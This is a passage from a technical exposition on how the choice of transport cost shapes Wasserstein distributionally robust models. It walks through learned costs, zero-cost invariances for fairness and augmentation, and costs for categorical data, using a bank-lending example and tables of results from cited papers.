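Without the coverage constraint, the method could solve the outer problem by scaling up Λ until the set contained almost nothing but the training data, which would undo the robustness. For a linear model, multiplying Λ by 100 divides the norm penalty by 10. When Ohnemus and colleagues removed the constraint in a portfolio test, the set could shrink enough to exclude the true distribution. A low worst-case loss is therefore evidence of a good transport cost only if something else determines which distributions must stay in the set.

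They can't check the constraint directly, because P is unknown. They use the bootstrap, which draws new samples of the same size from the original data with replacement. At least a share 1 − β of these samples must lie within the radius of the original data. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw the bootstrap samples and set the radius so that a share 1 − β of them lies inside the initial set.
2. Solve the robust problem for the current Λ.
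3. Calculate how small changes in Λ would affect the worst-case loss and the bootstrap distances.
4. Change Λ to reduce the worst-case loss, with a penalty if too many bootstrap samples fall outside the set, and return to step 2.

Under the paper's assumptions, with suitable step sizes, the algorithm converges to a critical point, where no small change in the matrix gives a first-order improvement. The matrix it finds need not be the best overall, because the Wasserstein distance isn't convex in the matrix factor that the algorithm adjusts. The outer problem can therefore have several local solutions, and the result may depend on the starting point.

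### What coverage guarantees

A simplified example shows how learning the transport cost can lower the worst-case loss without lowering coverage. Suppose the true population has the same shape as the bank's sample but may be shifted slightly from it because of sampling error. The errors in average income and average debt are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected loss rises by 1 for each unit that income falls and doesn't depend on debt.

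When income and debt have equal transport costs, the set needs a radius of 0.215 to contain the true population with 90% probability, so the worst-case loss is 0.215 above the sample loss. If the transport cost for debt is close to zero, only the error in income matters for coverage, and a limit of 0.164 on the income shift is enough for the same 90% probability. The added loss falls by 23%.

For sampling error, this is an improvement, because the bank gets a smaller upper bound on its losses with the same confidence. But suppose a recession lowers everyone's income by 0.2 relative to the sample. The equal-price set contains the new population, but the learned set doesn't, because it leaves less room for a fall in income, which can hurt the bank. Its extra room is for changes in debt that can't cause the bank harm.

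The bootstrap can't detect this problem. Every bootstrap sample consists of past cases, so the procedure measures how much samples from the same population vary. With 100 times as much data, the sampling errors in the example would be one tenth as large and the learned set would shrink accordingly, but the recession would be just as severe.

Even for sampling error, the coverage check is approximate. The paper's illustrative examples use only 20 bootstrap samples and β = 10%, so two samples may fall outside the set. If the true share outside were 10%, an estimate from 20 independent samples would have a standard error of almost 7 percentage points. The method also reuses the same bootstrap samples at every step, so it can overfit the matrix to them. Ohnemus and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee of coverage.

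In their portfolio experiment, they drew 10 datasets from each of 50 normal distributions of returns on three assets. The aim was to reduce the average loss in the worst tail of outcomes. To simplify the bootstrap, they also restricted the ambiguity set to normal distributions. On average, learning the cost reduced both the worst-case loss and the loss under the true distribution, with larger improvements for smaller samples. The learned cost also did better in a preliminary test with ten assets.

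In a two-asset illustration, the learned matrix raised the cost of moving probability toward low returns on both assets. A Mahalanobis cost is the same for a move and its reverse, so the matrix also raised the cost of moving probability toward high returns on both. This symmetry does no harm in a portfolio problem where high returns are welcome, but it means the matrix alone can't assign different costs to a crash and a boom.

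The regression experiment covered ten linear models with one input, again with ten datasets for each. The transport cost covered both the input and the label, so the method could learn how heavily to penalize label errors and how to combine them with input errors. The true and worst-case absolute errors both fell on average.

These experiments are good evidence that the method can reduce unnecessary caution about sampling error in small problems. The distances to the true distribution also suggest that the learned sets usually contained it. But every experiment tested on the same distribution that generated the training data, so the results don't show whether the learned cost helps or hurts under a deployment shift.

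### Learning from the performance of a controller

Wu and colleagues use a similar bilevel approach for control in a 2025 paper. For example, in a warehouse where stock rises with new orders and falls with uncertain demand, the controller chooses orders over several periods and can adjust them as it observes past demand. An upper limit on a tail-risk measure keeps the system within its operating constraints.

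The uncertain quantity is the full sequence of disturbances, so Λ can assign different transport costs to different patterns over time. For instance, several weeks of high demand in a row could have a lower transport cost than one high week followed by an equally low one. Wu and colleagues choose Λ to reduce the cost of running the controlled system from a range of starting states. Training from a single starting state could produce a matrix that works well only from that state.

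Their treatment of coverage is also stronger in principle, because their radius adjustment has a proven finite-sample guarantee, whereas Ohnemus and colleagues rely on the bootstrap. A crude rule shows why such a guarantee is possible. If a Euclidean ball has the required coverage, multiplying its radius by the square root of the largest eigenvalue of Λ gives a Mahalanobis ball that contains it, because the Mahalanobis length of a move is at most this factor times its Euclidean length.

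The crude rule can't lower the worst-case loss, however, because the new set contains the whole Euclidean ball. To be less cautious, a method needs a smaller radius, chosen so that the set still contains the true distribution but not necessarily the whole ball. Wu and colleagues report better performance than standard Wasserstein control in a numerical example and an inventory problem. Like the bootstrap check, their guarantee doesn't cover a change in demand after the controller goes into use.

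### Several environments

Data from several regions or years contain examples of real shifts. *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses such groups, called environments, to learn a separate price for each input. The method trains a robust model under the current prices and calculates its loss $L_e$ in each environment. It then adjusts the prices to reduce

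$$\text{average of the }L_e\;+\;\alpha\,\big(\max_e L_e-\min_e L_e\big),$$

and repeats. The second term, with weight α, discourages models that work well in one environment and badly in another. Inputs with a stable relation to the label become expensive to move, and the adversary spends more of its budget on the unstable ones.

Suppose the bank predicts the loss on a loan from standardized debt and the number of branch visits. In regions A and B, the loss equals debt plus an independent component with variance 1. The second input equals this component in region A, where it is very useful for prediction, and the negative of the component in region B. Region A supplies 90% of the training cases.

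The next table compares ordinary least squares with two robust models of order 2, both with ρ = 0.8 and frozen labels. The second robust model forbids changes in debt and leaves the transport cost of changing branch visits at 1.

| Training method | Weight on debt | Weight on visits | Squared error in A | Squared error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 3.24 |
| Robust, equal prices | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 2.08 |
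| Robust, changes in debt forbidden | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Equal transport costs shrink the weights on debt and branch visits by the same factor, which weakens the reliable feature, debt, and leaves much of the unreliable one in place. When only branch visits can change, the penalty removes them from the model and keeps debt at its correct weight, so the two regions have equal errors. The bank couldn't tell from the pooled training data alone that this choice is better, because the ordinary model has the lowest average error on those data. It also needs to know which region each case came from.

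These per-feature costs also suit a feature-only transport cost, under which each case keeps its label when its inputs move. Keeping the label is unrealistic for debt, because a population with more debt would also have larger losses. It is much more realistic for branch visits, since the same number of visits can go with quite different losses in different regions. A high cost on debt removes moves that would break the relation between debt and losses, which the bank has reason to trust.

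But the bank can learn only from differences between its environments. If branch visits had the same relation to losses in both regions, the method could treat them as stable and assign a high transport cost to changes in them. The model would then be poorly protected if that relation later changed. A stable relation also doesn't rule out new measurement errors. If applicants begin to understate their debts, the recorded debt changes while the eventual loss doesn't, and a high transport cost on debt excludes this kind of shift.

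### Observed displacements

The most direct evidence about which moves are likely comes from following the same cases over time. If the bank records the inputs of m borrowers at two dates, each borrower has a displacement $\Delta_j=x'_j-x_j$. *ReshapeOT* (2026) estimates a Mahalanobis cost from the second moments of displacements. In a simple version of the idea, we calculate

$$S=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\Delta_j\Delta_j^\top,\qquad \Lambda=S^{-1}.$$

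Directions in which borrowers moved a lot become cheap. Among all Mahalanobis costs whose unit ellipses have the same volume, this one, after rescaling, gives the observed moves the lowest average squared length. It has a useful interpretation in robust training as well. The dual norm of the weights becomes

$$\|w\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}=\sqrt{w^\top S\,w}=\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m(w^\top\Delta_j)^2},$$

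which is the root mean square change in the model's predictions between the two dates. The penalty discourages models whose predictions would have changed a lot when the same borrowers' inputs changed.

Suppose standardized incomes fell by 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Debts had no average change and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two changes were uncorrelated. The second moments are 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25 for income and 0.1² = 0.01 for debt, and their inverses give Λ = diag(4, 100). A 0.5-unit change in income then has the same length as a 0.1-unit change in debt. Using the covariance of the changes instead would give only 0.09 for income, because it subtracts the average fall, which may be the part of the shift the bank most needs to withstand.

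This cost can be low for changes in income even if income is the best predictor of repayment, whereas metric learning from labels would make it high. The displacements also suggest a radius. With two inputs, the average squared length of the observed moves is exactly 2, so an order-2 ball of radius √2 around the earlier population contains the later one, provided the labels stay the same. With d inputs, the radius is √d. A smaller radius can be enough, because the optimal transport plan may have a lower cost than matching all borrowers to their later selves.

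Many datasets contain samples from two dates but don't link records of the same person. A modeler could estimate the displacements by finding an optimal-transport plan between the samples, but computing the plan requires the cost that the modeler is trying to learn from the displacements. The plan also minimizes the total transport cost, so it can miss movement that occurred. If two borrowers swap incomes, the two samples are identical and the plan shows no movement.

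Direct records can also contain too few independent displacements. If there are fewer than there are inputs, S has no inverse, because some directions never occur in the data. Leaving those directions at infinite cost would mean assuming that the data can't shift along them. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of S before inverting it gives them a high but finite cost, and the size of the constant then determines how much protection the model has against changes not yet observed.

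## How can a cost say that some changes do not matter?

A modeler sometimes knows that a change should not affect a prediction. Tilting a camera doesn't change what is in front of it, and a hiring system should rate a résumé the same way whatever name is at the top. The modeler can express this by setting the transport cost of such changes to zero or near zero. The adversary can then make them almost without limit, so the model is protected only if it ignores them.

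### A direction that costs almost nothing

Suppose the bank predicts the loss on a loan from the applicant's debt and a neighborhood score. The two inputs are uncorrelated, each has a standard deviation of 1, and the loss equals debt plus score plus independent noise with variance 1. The bank wants the model to ignore the score, perhaps because the law forbids its use or because the agency that produces it is about to change its method. It chooses a Mahalanobis cost with Λ = diag(1, v), where v is the price of changing the score. The dual norm in the penalty is then

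$$\|w\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}=\sqrt{w_1^2+\frac{w_2^2}{v}}.$$

At v = 0.0001, a weight of 1 on the score adds as much to the penalty as a weight of 100 on debt. As v falls to zero, the penalty on any fixed nonzero $w_2$ grows without limit, so $w_2$ must also go to zero. The table gives the best weights for squared loss at order 2, with frozen labels, a large sample and ρ = 0.1.

| Price v | Furthest common shift in the score | Weight on debt | Weight on score | Mean squared error without a shift |
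|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 1.09 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 1.85 |
| 0.001 | 3.2 | 0.86 | 0.006 | 2.01 |
| 0 | Unlimited | 0.86 | 0 | 2.02 |

The second column is ρ/√v, which is how far everyone's score can move together. The model keeps most of its weight on the score until this distance approaches the score's standard deviation. Whether v is small enough to make changes in the score nearly free therefore depends on the radius ρ, and a bank that halves ρ must divide v by four to get the same protection in that direction. A model that is invariant to the score ignores a useful input, and the last column shows that this doubles the error on the original population.

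If v is zero, as it can be when metric learning produces a zero-cost direction, $w_2$ must be zero too. If a zero-cost direction a mixes several inputs, the weights must satisfy $w^\top a=0$. For example, if raising income and debt by the same amount has zero cost, the weights (1, −1) satisfy this condition, so the model can still use the difference between income and debt.

### Free moves and data augmentation

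For models that aren't linear, it helps to look at the ambiguity set when the radius is zero. Let O(x) be the set of inputs that x can reach at no cost. With frozen labels, the worst-case loss at ρ = 0 is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \sup_{x'\in O(x_i)}\ell\big(w;(x',y_i)\big).$$

This is a worst-case form of data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the training cases with their original labels. Ordinary augmentation averages the loss over the copies. *Group-invariant Coresets for Data-efficient Active Learning* (Ayres, Bermudez and colleagues, 2026) writes this average as an expectation over randomly drawn transformations. If a photograph's four quarter-turns have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2, ordinary augmentation uses their average, 0.6, and the worst-case form uses the largest, 2. The augmented dataset is in the zero-radius set, so a low worst-case loss guarantees a low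 average loss over the copies, but the reverse doesn't hold.

With a positive radius, the adversary can also make moves that have a nonzero transport cost. Its options depend on how the modeler decides which inputs are interchangeable.

**Transformations from a group.** A group is a collection of transformations that includes doing nothing, contains an inverse for each member, and stays closed when two members are applied in turn. Rotations are the usual example. The cost is the distance that remains after the best transformation:

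$$c_G(x,x')=\min_{g\in G}\|g x-x'\|^p.$$

All the rotated versions of an image become interchangeable. Mathematicians call this set the image's orbit. Putting the cost into the dual formula gives

$$\sup_{x'}\big[\ell(x')-\lambda c_G(x_i,x')\big]=\sup_{g\in G}\ \sup_{x'}\big[\ell(x')-\lambda\|g x_i-x'\|^p\big].$$

The adversary can therefore choose the worst rotation at zero transport cost, and any further change incurs the usual cost. Training amounts to worst-case rotation augmentation followed by ordinary Wasserstein robustness.

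The transformations should preserve distances, because otherwise the cost can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose G contains every change of brightness. A photograph of a cat, dimmed until it is almost black, is very close to an almost black photograph of a dog, so the cost of moving from the cat to the dim dog is close to zero. Brightening the dim dog has zero cost. But moving directly from the cat to the bright dog can have a high cost. One remedy is to replace each image with a standard version, for example by scaling its brightest pixel to 1, and to measure distances between the standard versions. Ayres and colleagues use standard versions like these to decide which images people should label, so that they don't pay for labels on several copies of the same picture.

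Under $c_G$, each image can turn by its own angle. This suits photographs from hand-held phones, but a scanner mounted upside down turns every page the same way. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) defines a distance for this second case, which applies one transformation to a whole distribution before computing the transport. *Relative Translation Invariant Wasserstein Distance* (2024) also treats two distributions as the same if a single rotation or reflection turns one into the other. For a compact group such as the rotations, the ambiguity set is the union of the ordinary balls around every rotated copy of the training data. This set is smaller than the one from $c_G$ at the same radius, and is probably the better choice when the source of the change affects every image in the same way.

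Invariance can also arise when no change has zero transport cost. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (2026) shows in a lemma that if the reference distribution has certain symmetries, averaging an optimal robust model over them gives another optimal model with the same symmetries. Requiring the model to have these symmetries therefore does not worsen the optimal value of the robust objective.

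**Representations.** A representation φ turns an input into a list of features, often the activations in one layer of a neural network. The cost is

$$c_\varphi(x,x')=\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\|^p,$$

so two inputs with the same features are interchangeable, however different their pixels are. The corresponding augmentation searches for inputs that raise the loss while their features change little. Nobody has to list the harmless transformations, but nobody has checked them either.

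**Transformation parameters.** Here the modeler writes down a family of transformations T(x, θ), such as multiplying the red, green and blue channels by amounts that depend on θ, and charges for the size of θ:

$$c_T(x,x')=\min\{\|\theta\|:\ T(x,\theta)=x'\},$$

with an infinite cost if no θ turns x into x′. No input is fully interchangeable with another, but a recolored image can be close in cost and far away in pixels. The corresponding augmentation applies only the listed transformations and limits their average size, so some images can change a lot if others change little.

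### Different distributions at distance zero

If a cost assigns zero to some changes, two different distributions can be at distance zero. For example, when rotation has zero cost, a dataset of upright photographs is at distance zero from a dataset of the same photographs upside down. Blanchet and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the cost is zero only between identical points. When they measure distance after a transformation Φ, they therefore require Φ to be injective, meaning that no two inputs share the same features. Rotation costs violate the assumption about zero cost, and most network representations are not injective.

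Much of the theory still holds when the cost is not a metric. Kuhn and colleagues require only that moving a point to itself has zero cost. *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* makes the same assumption and notes that none of its costs are metrics. The dual formula still holds, as the derivation for rotations illustrates.

Making v slightly positive instead of zero changes the behavior at small radii. People often let ρ shrink as the sample grows, so that the robust model approaches the best model for the population. With v = 0 in the bank's problem, the weight on the score is zero at every positive radius, and the error never falls below 2. With v = 0.001, the weight returns to 1 as ρ goes to zero, and the error falls to 1. A small positive v therefore stops protecting against changes in the score as ρ shrinks, unless v shrinks too.

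A modeler who wants the standard theory to apply can add a small multiple of the squared distance between inputs to the cost. The new cost, $\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\|^2+\epsilon\|x-x'\|^2$, is positive between any two different inputs. If ε is small, the adversary can still make large changes that leave φ(x) unchanged.

Zero-cost moves can also appear by accident. SkWDRO lets users program their own costs, and its guide gives an example for points on a sphere. The formula in that example assigns infinite cost to moving a point to the opposite half of the sphere, but the sample code returns zero. Testing a custom cost on a few moves that should be impossible can catch such errors.

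### Names, gender and race

Researchers have long tested employers for discrimination by sending out résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, turned this audit into a training method, SenSR. The method is meant to achieve individual fairness, which requires a model to treat comparable people alike. The transport cost defines who counts as comparable.

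The modeler supplies a set of sensitive directions, and the method measures only the part of a move that lies outside them. If P is the projection onto the span of the sensitive directions, the cost is

$$c(x,x')=(x-x')^\top(I-P)(x-x'),$$

with labels frozen. This is a squared Mahalanobis distance whose matrix has eigenvalues of 0 and 1. During training, the algorithm first searches along the free directions for changes that raise the loss, then searches in all directions and charges for the part outside the free ones, and finally updates the model on the altered cases.

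The first test used a network that classifies words as positive or negative from their GloVe embeddings, lists of 300 numbers that summarize how people use each word. An ordinary network was 95% accurate on such words but gave quite different sentiment scores to people's names. Yurochkin and colleagues compared average scores for 94 names typical of white and African-American men and women. They also compared scores for two sentences, one suggesting Italian food and the other Mexican.

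| Training method | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Robust with a Euclidean cost | 94% | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Ordinary, after deleting the sensitive directions | 94% | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR, directions from a list of baby names | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, directions from the 94 test names | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

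The second row is the most informative comparison for the choice of cost, because that model is also distributionally robust but has no free directions. Its race gap is 13 times as large as that of the model with free directions from baby names. Those directions came from about 11,000 names of New York City babies, and only 32 of these were among the test names, so the model had to generalize.

Deleting the sensitive directions from the inputs prevents them from affecting a model's output, yet it left larger gaps than SenSR did. This is probably because 50 directions estimated from baby names don't capture everything that distinguishes the test names. The test names still differ slightly in the remaining directions, and these differences can greatly change an ordinary network's output. SenSR's positive radius also limits the effect of small moves outside the free directions.

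The last row shows the danger of a list that is too specific. Using the test names themselves reduced the gaps between names further, but the cuisine gap was almost five times as large as with the baby names. Yurochkin and colleagues call this fairness overfitting and warn that people need separate data to check for it.

In the second test, models predicted whether each of about 45,000 people in the Adult census data earned at least $50,000. The sensitive directions were the gender column, the race column, and a direction along which the other inputs predict gender. The third matters because marital status and occupation can reveal a person's gender even if the model ignores the gender column. Yurochkin and colleagues changed each person from a husband to a wife or the reverse and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. It stayed the same for 84.8% of people with ordinary training,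 86.8% after deleting the sensitive directions, and 93.4% with SenSR.

SenSR also reduced the typical gender gap in the rate of correct predictions within each income class from 0.179 to 0.068. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two income classes, fell from 82.9% to 78.9%. The invariance hardly reduced accuracy for sentiment, where a person's name should carry no information about the label, but reduced it more for income, which was related to gender in the data.

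The accompanying theorem offers less support than the experiments. It assumes that the loss of every candidate model changes by at most a constant times the fair distance. If the fair distance along a direction is zero, this assumption holds only for models whose loss does not change in that direction. If the distance is small but positive, the assumption can hold for other models too, but the constant may be very large, which makes the guarantee weak.

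### Digits and streets from unseen domains

In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) used a representation cost to prepare image models for new conditions. Their φ is the last hidden layer of the network they are training, and labels cannot change. They train the network, alter each image to raise the loss minus λ times the cost, add the altered copies to the data, and repeat this for K rounds. They set λ in advance instead of deriving it from a radius.

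They trained on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and tested on four other collections: photographs of house numbers (SVHN), MNIST digits on photographic backgrounds (MNIST-M), synthetic digits (SYN) and handwritten digits from mail (USPS). The table shows the results after four rounds.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Augmentation, λ = 1 | Range over λ from 0.000001 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
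| SVHN | 28.3% | 33.5% | 30.4–34.6% |
| MNIST-M | 54.8% | 58.4% | 56.7–60.1% |
| SYN | 40.6% | 44.1% | 41.8–45.0% |
| USPS | 78.9% | 76.8% | 76.3–78.4% |

Accuracy improved on the three datasets that look least like MNIST and fell slightly on USPS, which resembles MNIST. Volpi and colleagues attribute the fall to the method's focus on the worst case, which leads it away from populations close to the training data.

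The last column gives reason to doubt how much the cost contributed, because multiplying its weight, λ, by ten billion hardly changed the results. At the lowest values of λ, the cost barely affects the search, and the limit of 15 search steps per image probably keeps the changes small. Distance between features did better than distance between pixels in a direct comparison at λ = 10,000 and one round. Still, much of the gain may come from adding adversarial copies of any kind.

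Basing the cost on the network's own last-layer features also creates a difficulty. The network's loss depends on an image only through these features, so a zero-cost move can't change the loss. If adding color to a gray digit left the features unchanged, as Volpi and colleagues hope for shifts that preserve meaning, the network would already handle colored digits. Any shift that hurts the network must change its features and therefore have a positive cost, so all the protection comes from covering such shifts.

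The penalty makes the same point. Let $w_j$ be the last-layer weights for class j and $p_j$ the probability that the network gives that class. For large λ, and if the features can take any value, the loss on a case with label y becomes approximately

$$\ell+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big\|w_y-\sum_j p_j w_j\Big\|_2^2 .$$

(The paper's theorem omits the 2, but its proof includes it.) The added term involves the last layer's weights and does not directly constrain which features the earlier layers compute. Doubling all the features and halving the last layer's weights would cut the penalty to a quarter without changing any prediction. In practice, the altered images do train the earlier layers, because the method adds them to the dataset.

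Effects on simulated street scenes were larger but less consistent. Models had to label every pixel and were scored from 0 to 100 on how well their predicted regions overlapped the true ones. For a model trained on highway scenes at night, the average score over ten test conditions rose from 13.1 to 21.8. For a model trained on spring scenes in a New York-like city, the average fell from 20.2 to 17.9, with lower scores in nine of the ten conditions. Adversarial augmentation has remained in use for unfamiliar conditions. For example, *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023) addresses settings such as autonomous driving.

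### Certificates for changes of color

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) defines the transport cost on transformation parameters, which makes it possible to prove lower bounds on a classifier's accuracy for every distribution within an order-1 Wasserstein ball. The paper describes these distribution shifts as covariate shifts, but labels stay fixed as the inputs move, so the earlier distinction between moving inputs and covariate shift applies.

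Their method, smoothing, applies a random transformation to each image before the model classifies it. If one image is a slightly recolored version of another, the random versions of the two overlap heavily, and the model must have similar average accuracy on both. Let ψ(t) be an upper bound on the total variation between the random versions of two images at distance t. The average accuracies on the two images then differ by at most ψ(t). If ψ is concave, averaging over the optimal transport plan gives

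$$|\text{accuracy on the data}-\text{accuracy after the shift}|\ \le\ \psi(\rho).$$

The bound holds without assumptions about the model's architecture or smoothness. For color shifts, one unit of θ doubles the intensity of a channel before the image is rescaled. With Gaussian smoothing of standard deviation σ, $\psi(\rho)=\mathrm{erf}\big(\rho/(2\sqrt2\,\sigma)\big)$, where erf is the error function. If σ = 1, an average shift of 0.2 can reduce accuracy by at most 8 percentage points, and an average shift of 1 by at most 38. A larger σ lowers these maximum losses, but the model then has to classify more heavily distorted images.

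Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. For small shifts, the guaranteed accuracy was often higher than the accuracy an ordinary model achieved under random shifts of the same size.

Sometimes the bound doesn't depend on the size of the shift. Hues lie on a circle, so rotating an image's hues by a uniformly random angle gives the same distribution of images whatever the original hue was. In effect, smoothing gives hue changes zero transport cost. Another version of the method keeps one randomly chosen color channel and guarantees 87.1% accuracy under color shifts of any size, presumably because rescaling a single channel to a maximum of 1 cancels any earlier multiplication. This version discards the relations between the channels, which are most of what people mean by color.

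### When the invariance is wrong

The main objection to free moves is that they delete information that the modeler may wrongly think is useless. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. Suppose half the training images are 6s, half are 9s, and rotation is free. The adversary can turn half of each class upside down while keeping the labels, which makes the two classes look roughly the same. No classifier can then do much better than guessing, however small the radius is.

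Ayres and colleagues require the distribution of labels to be the same for an input and all its transformed versions, and such a cost violates this condition. They say that rotation typically leaves class labels unchanged, which is reasonable for photographs of airplanes but false for digits. A modeler can test the condition before training by transforming a sample of cases and asking people to relabel them.

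If the condition holds only for small changes, a positive cost is safer than a zero cost. For the bank's check-reading software, the cost might be one unit per degree of rotation. With an order-1 radius of 15, the adversary can tilt every digit by 15 degrees, but can turn at most 15/180, or 8.3%, of them upside down. An infinite cost for rotations beyond 30 degrees rules out turning any digit upside down. The cost can also cover inputs and labels together, so that turning a 6 upside down has zero cost only if its label changes to 9.

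In fairness problems, the user may intend to discard predictive information. Gender helped to predict income in the census data, and a user of SenSR accepts lower accuracy so that the predictions depend less on gender. Accuracy on the original population can't show whether that choice is right, because a mistaken invariance can lower accuracy as much as one chosen for fairness.

A learned representation is harder to check than a list of transformations. If φ comes from a separate model that ignores a detail the task requires, such as a small lesion in a medical scan, the cost makes healthy and diseased scans interchangeable. Conversely, if a harmless change of scanner alters the features a lot, the real shift may lie outside the radius. Volpi and colleagues cite evidence that distances between the features of large networks usually track differences in meaning. This is a fair reason to use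 a representation trained on broad data, but it is weaker support for features learned from 10,000 gray digits, because the network cannot learn from them which changes of color or background are harmless.

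## How can a cost exclude data that could not occur?

Zero-cost moves enlarge the ambiguity set, but a modeler may also want to shrink it by excluding impossible data. A norm assigns a finite cost to moving data to any point in the input space, including points that no real process would produce. So the adversary can present the bank with an applicant who owns 0.4 of a home, or a 20-year-old with 30 years at the same employer. No such person will apply, so any accuracy the model gives up to handle them is wasted.

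A modeler can exclude impossible data in three ways. The first is to assign infinite cost to moves from particular origins to particular destinations, as a feature-only cost does for moves that change the label. The second is to limit the support, the set of points where mass may end up. This forbids a destination whatever the origin, which is equivalent to assigning infinite cost to every move there. The third is to constrain the transport plan, which restricts how moves can be combined.

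A transport cost defined on pairs of points cannot replace a constraint on the whole transport plan. Suppose a credit agency records incomes with errors that average out. The adversary may then move half of a case's mass up by one unit and half down by one unit, but may not move all of it the same way. The transport cost of this split is the average of the costs of moving the whole case up and moving it down. The lower of these two costs can't exceed their average, so any transport budget that allows the split also allows moving the whole case in the lower-cost direction.

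### Categories are not numbers

A bank's data usually mix numbers with categories such as type of job. The standard encoding turns a category with k values into k − 1 columns of zeros and ones, at most one of which is 1. A retired applicant might be (0, 0), an employee (1, 0) and a self-employed applicant (0, 1). A Euclidean cost on these columns lets mass move to (0.5, 3), which matches no type of job. It also puts employees √2 times as far from self-employed applicants as from retired ones, only because of the encoding.

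Selvi, Belbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Wasserstein Logistic Regression with Mixed Features*, count changes instead. If x holds the numerical inputs and v the categories, the cost is

$$c = \|x-x'\| + \big(\text{number of categories in which } v \text{ and } v' \text{ differ}\big)^{1/s} + \kappa\,\mathbf 1\{y\ne y'\},$$

and mass may end up only at legal values. With s = 1, changing four categories costs four times as much as changing one. With s = 2, it costs twice as much. Belbasi, Selvi and Wiesemann (2023), in *It's All in the Mix*, add a weight to the middle term, which sets the price of a category change relative to a unit of the numerical inputs, and extend the method to other losses.

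Selvi and colleagues used a simulation to show what goes wrong when a modeler treats a category as a number. Their single input z, equal to +1 or −1, affects the label through a logistic model with a true weight of 1. They compared the counting cost with the numerical cost ½|z − z′|. Both equal 1 when z switches between +1 and −1. The numerical cost shrank the weight so much that the true value lay outside the middle 70% of its estimates at every sample size. With 250 cases, its worst-case distribution put some mass at z = 15,312.

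The penalties explain the shrinkage. A legal change turns a score of w into −w, which raises the logistic loss by w. A radius of ρ therefore adds ρw to the loss if at least a share ρ of the cases have positive scores. In the numerical version, each unit of the radius allows a move of length 2, so the order-1 formula adds 2ρw. The extra ρw comes from mass sent far outside the legal values. With one input, the bank could recover the same model by halving the radius, but with a mix of categorical and truly numerical inputs, one radius generally can't correct all the penalties.

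When mass can move only to legal values, the adversary can also run out of changes that raise the loss. Suppose the loss is the hinge loss with w = 1, labels are frozen, and z matches the label in 80% of cases. Changing z in a matching case raises its loss from 0 to 2, and changing it in any other case lowers the loss. The adversary can therefore raise the average loss by at most 1.6. If z matches the label in 60% of cases, the maximum is 1.2, even though w is the same.

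Belbasi and colleagues prove that, for large enough radii, no penalty on the weights reproduces the worst-case loss when the data contain both numbers and categories. The theorem is informative only about penalties that stay the same when the data change, because for any single dataset one can define a penalty as the difference between the worst-case loss and the training loss.

Fractional values do no harm if the transport cost is chosen well. Belbasi and colleagues let the encoded categories take any value between the legal ones and show that a suitable metric leaves the fitted models unchanged. The loss of a linear model is convex in the inputs, and their metric is concave as mass moves away from a legal value. The loss minus λ times the cost is then convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners are the legal values. The largest-coordinate distance doesn't have this property.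 It assigns a cost of 1 to changing a retired applicant into an employee but only 0.5 to moving to (0.5, 0.5), so the adversary can create impossible applicants at a lower cost.

The number of legal combinations grows exponentially, but sorting keeps the search short. A linear model's loss depends only on its score, so for any number of changes, the adversary should change the categories that move the score furthest in one direction. With 20 yes/no inputs, this leaves 21 candidates per direction instead of about a million. On simulated data with 2,500 cases and 30 inputs, three quarters of them categorical, an algorithm using this idea fitted a hinge-loss model in about 1.2 seconds. The equivalent problem with fractional values took 147 seconds.

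The gains in accuracy are mostly modest. Selvi and colleagues tested logistic regression on 14 categorical datasets. With κ equal to the number of categorical inputs, the counting cost had a lower error than the numerical version on 12 of them, but only two of the improvements exceeded one percentage point. On the audiology data, its error was much higher, at 14.4% against 7.5%. Adding a Lasso penalty reduced its error to 3.9%, so a realistic ambiguity set can evidently provide too little regularization when there are many inputs and few cases. Belbasi and colleagues later tested the counting cost on eight full datasets, again with logistic loss. It did better on five, tied on two and did worse on one. The largest improvement was on lymphography, where the error fell from 17.4% to 14.7%.

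A cost that counts changes doesn't rule out impossible combinations of legal values, such as a first-time borrower with a previous default. The modeler can forbid these too, but the search then needs a different algorithm, because the sorting method relies on every combination being legal.

### Distances along the data

Numerical inputs can also leave large regions empty. Suppose incomes rise and then fall with age, so that the bank's cases lie along an arch, a half-circle of radius 1 in standardized units. The youngest and oldest applicants are 2 units apart in a straight line but 3.14 units apart along the arch. The midpoint of the straight line represents a middle-aged applicant with a very low income, 1 unit away from every case in the data.

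Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry*, make mass travel along the data. They link each training case to its k nearest neighbors and let mass flow only along these links. The distance between two weightings $p^0$ and $p^1$ of the cases is the least energy needed to turn one into the other:

$$\mathrm{GW}^2(p^0,p^1)=\inf_{v}\int_0^1\frac12\sum_{(i,j)}m_{ij}(p_t)\,v_{ij}^2\,dt .$$

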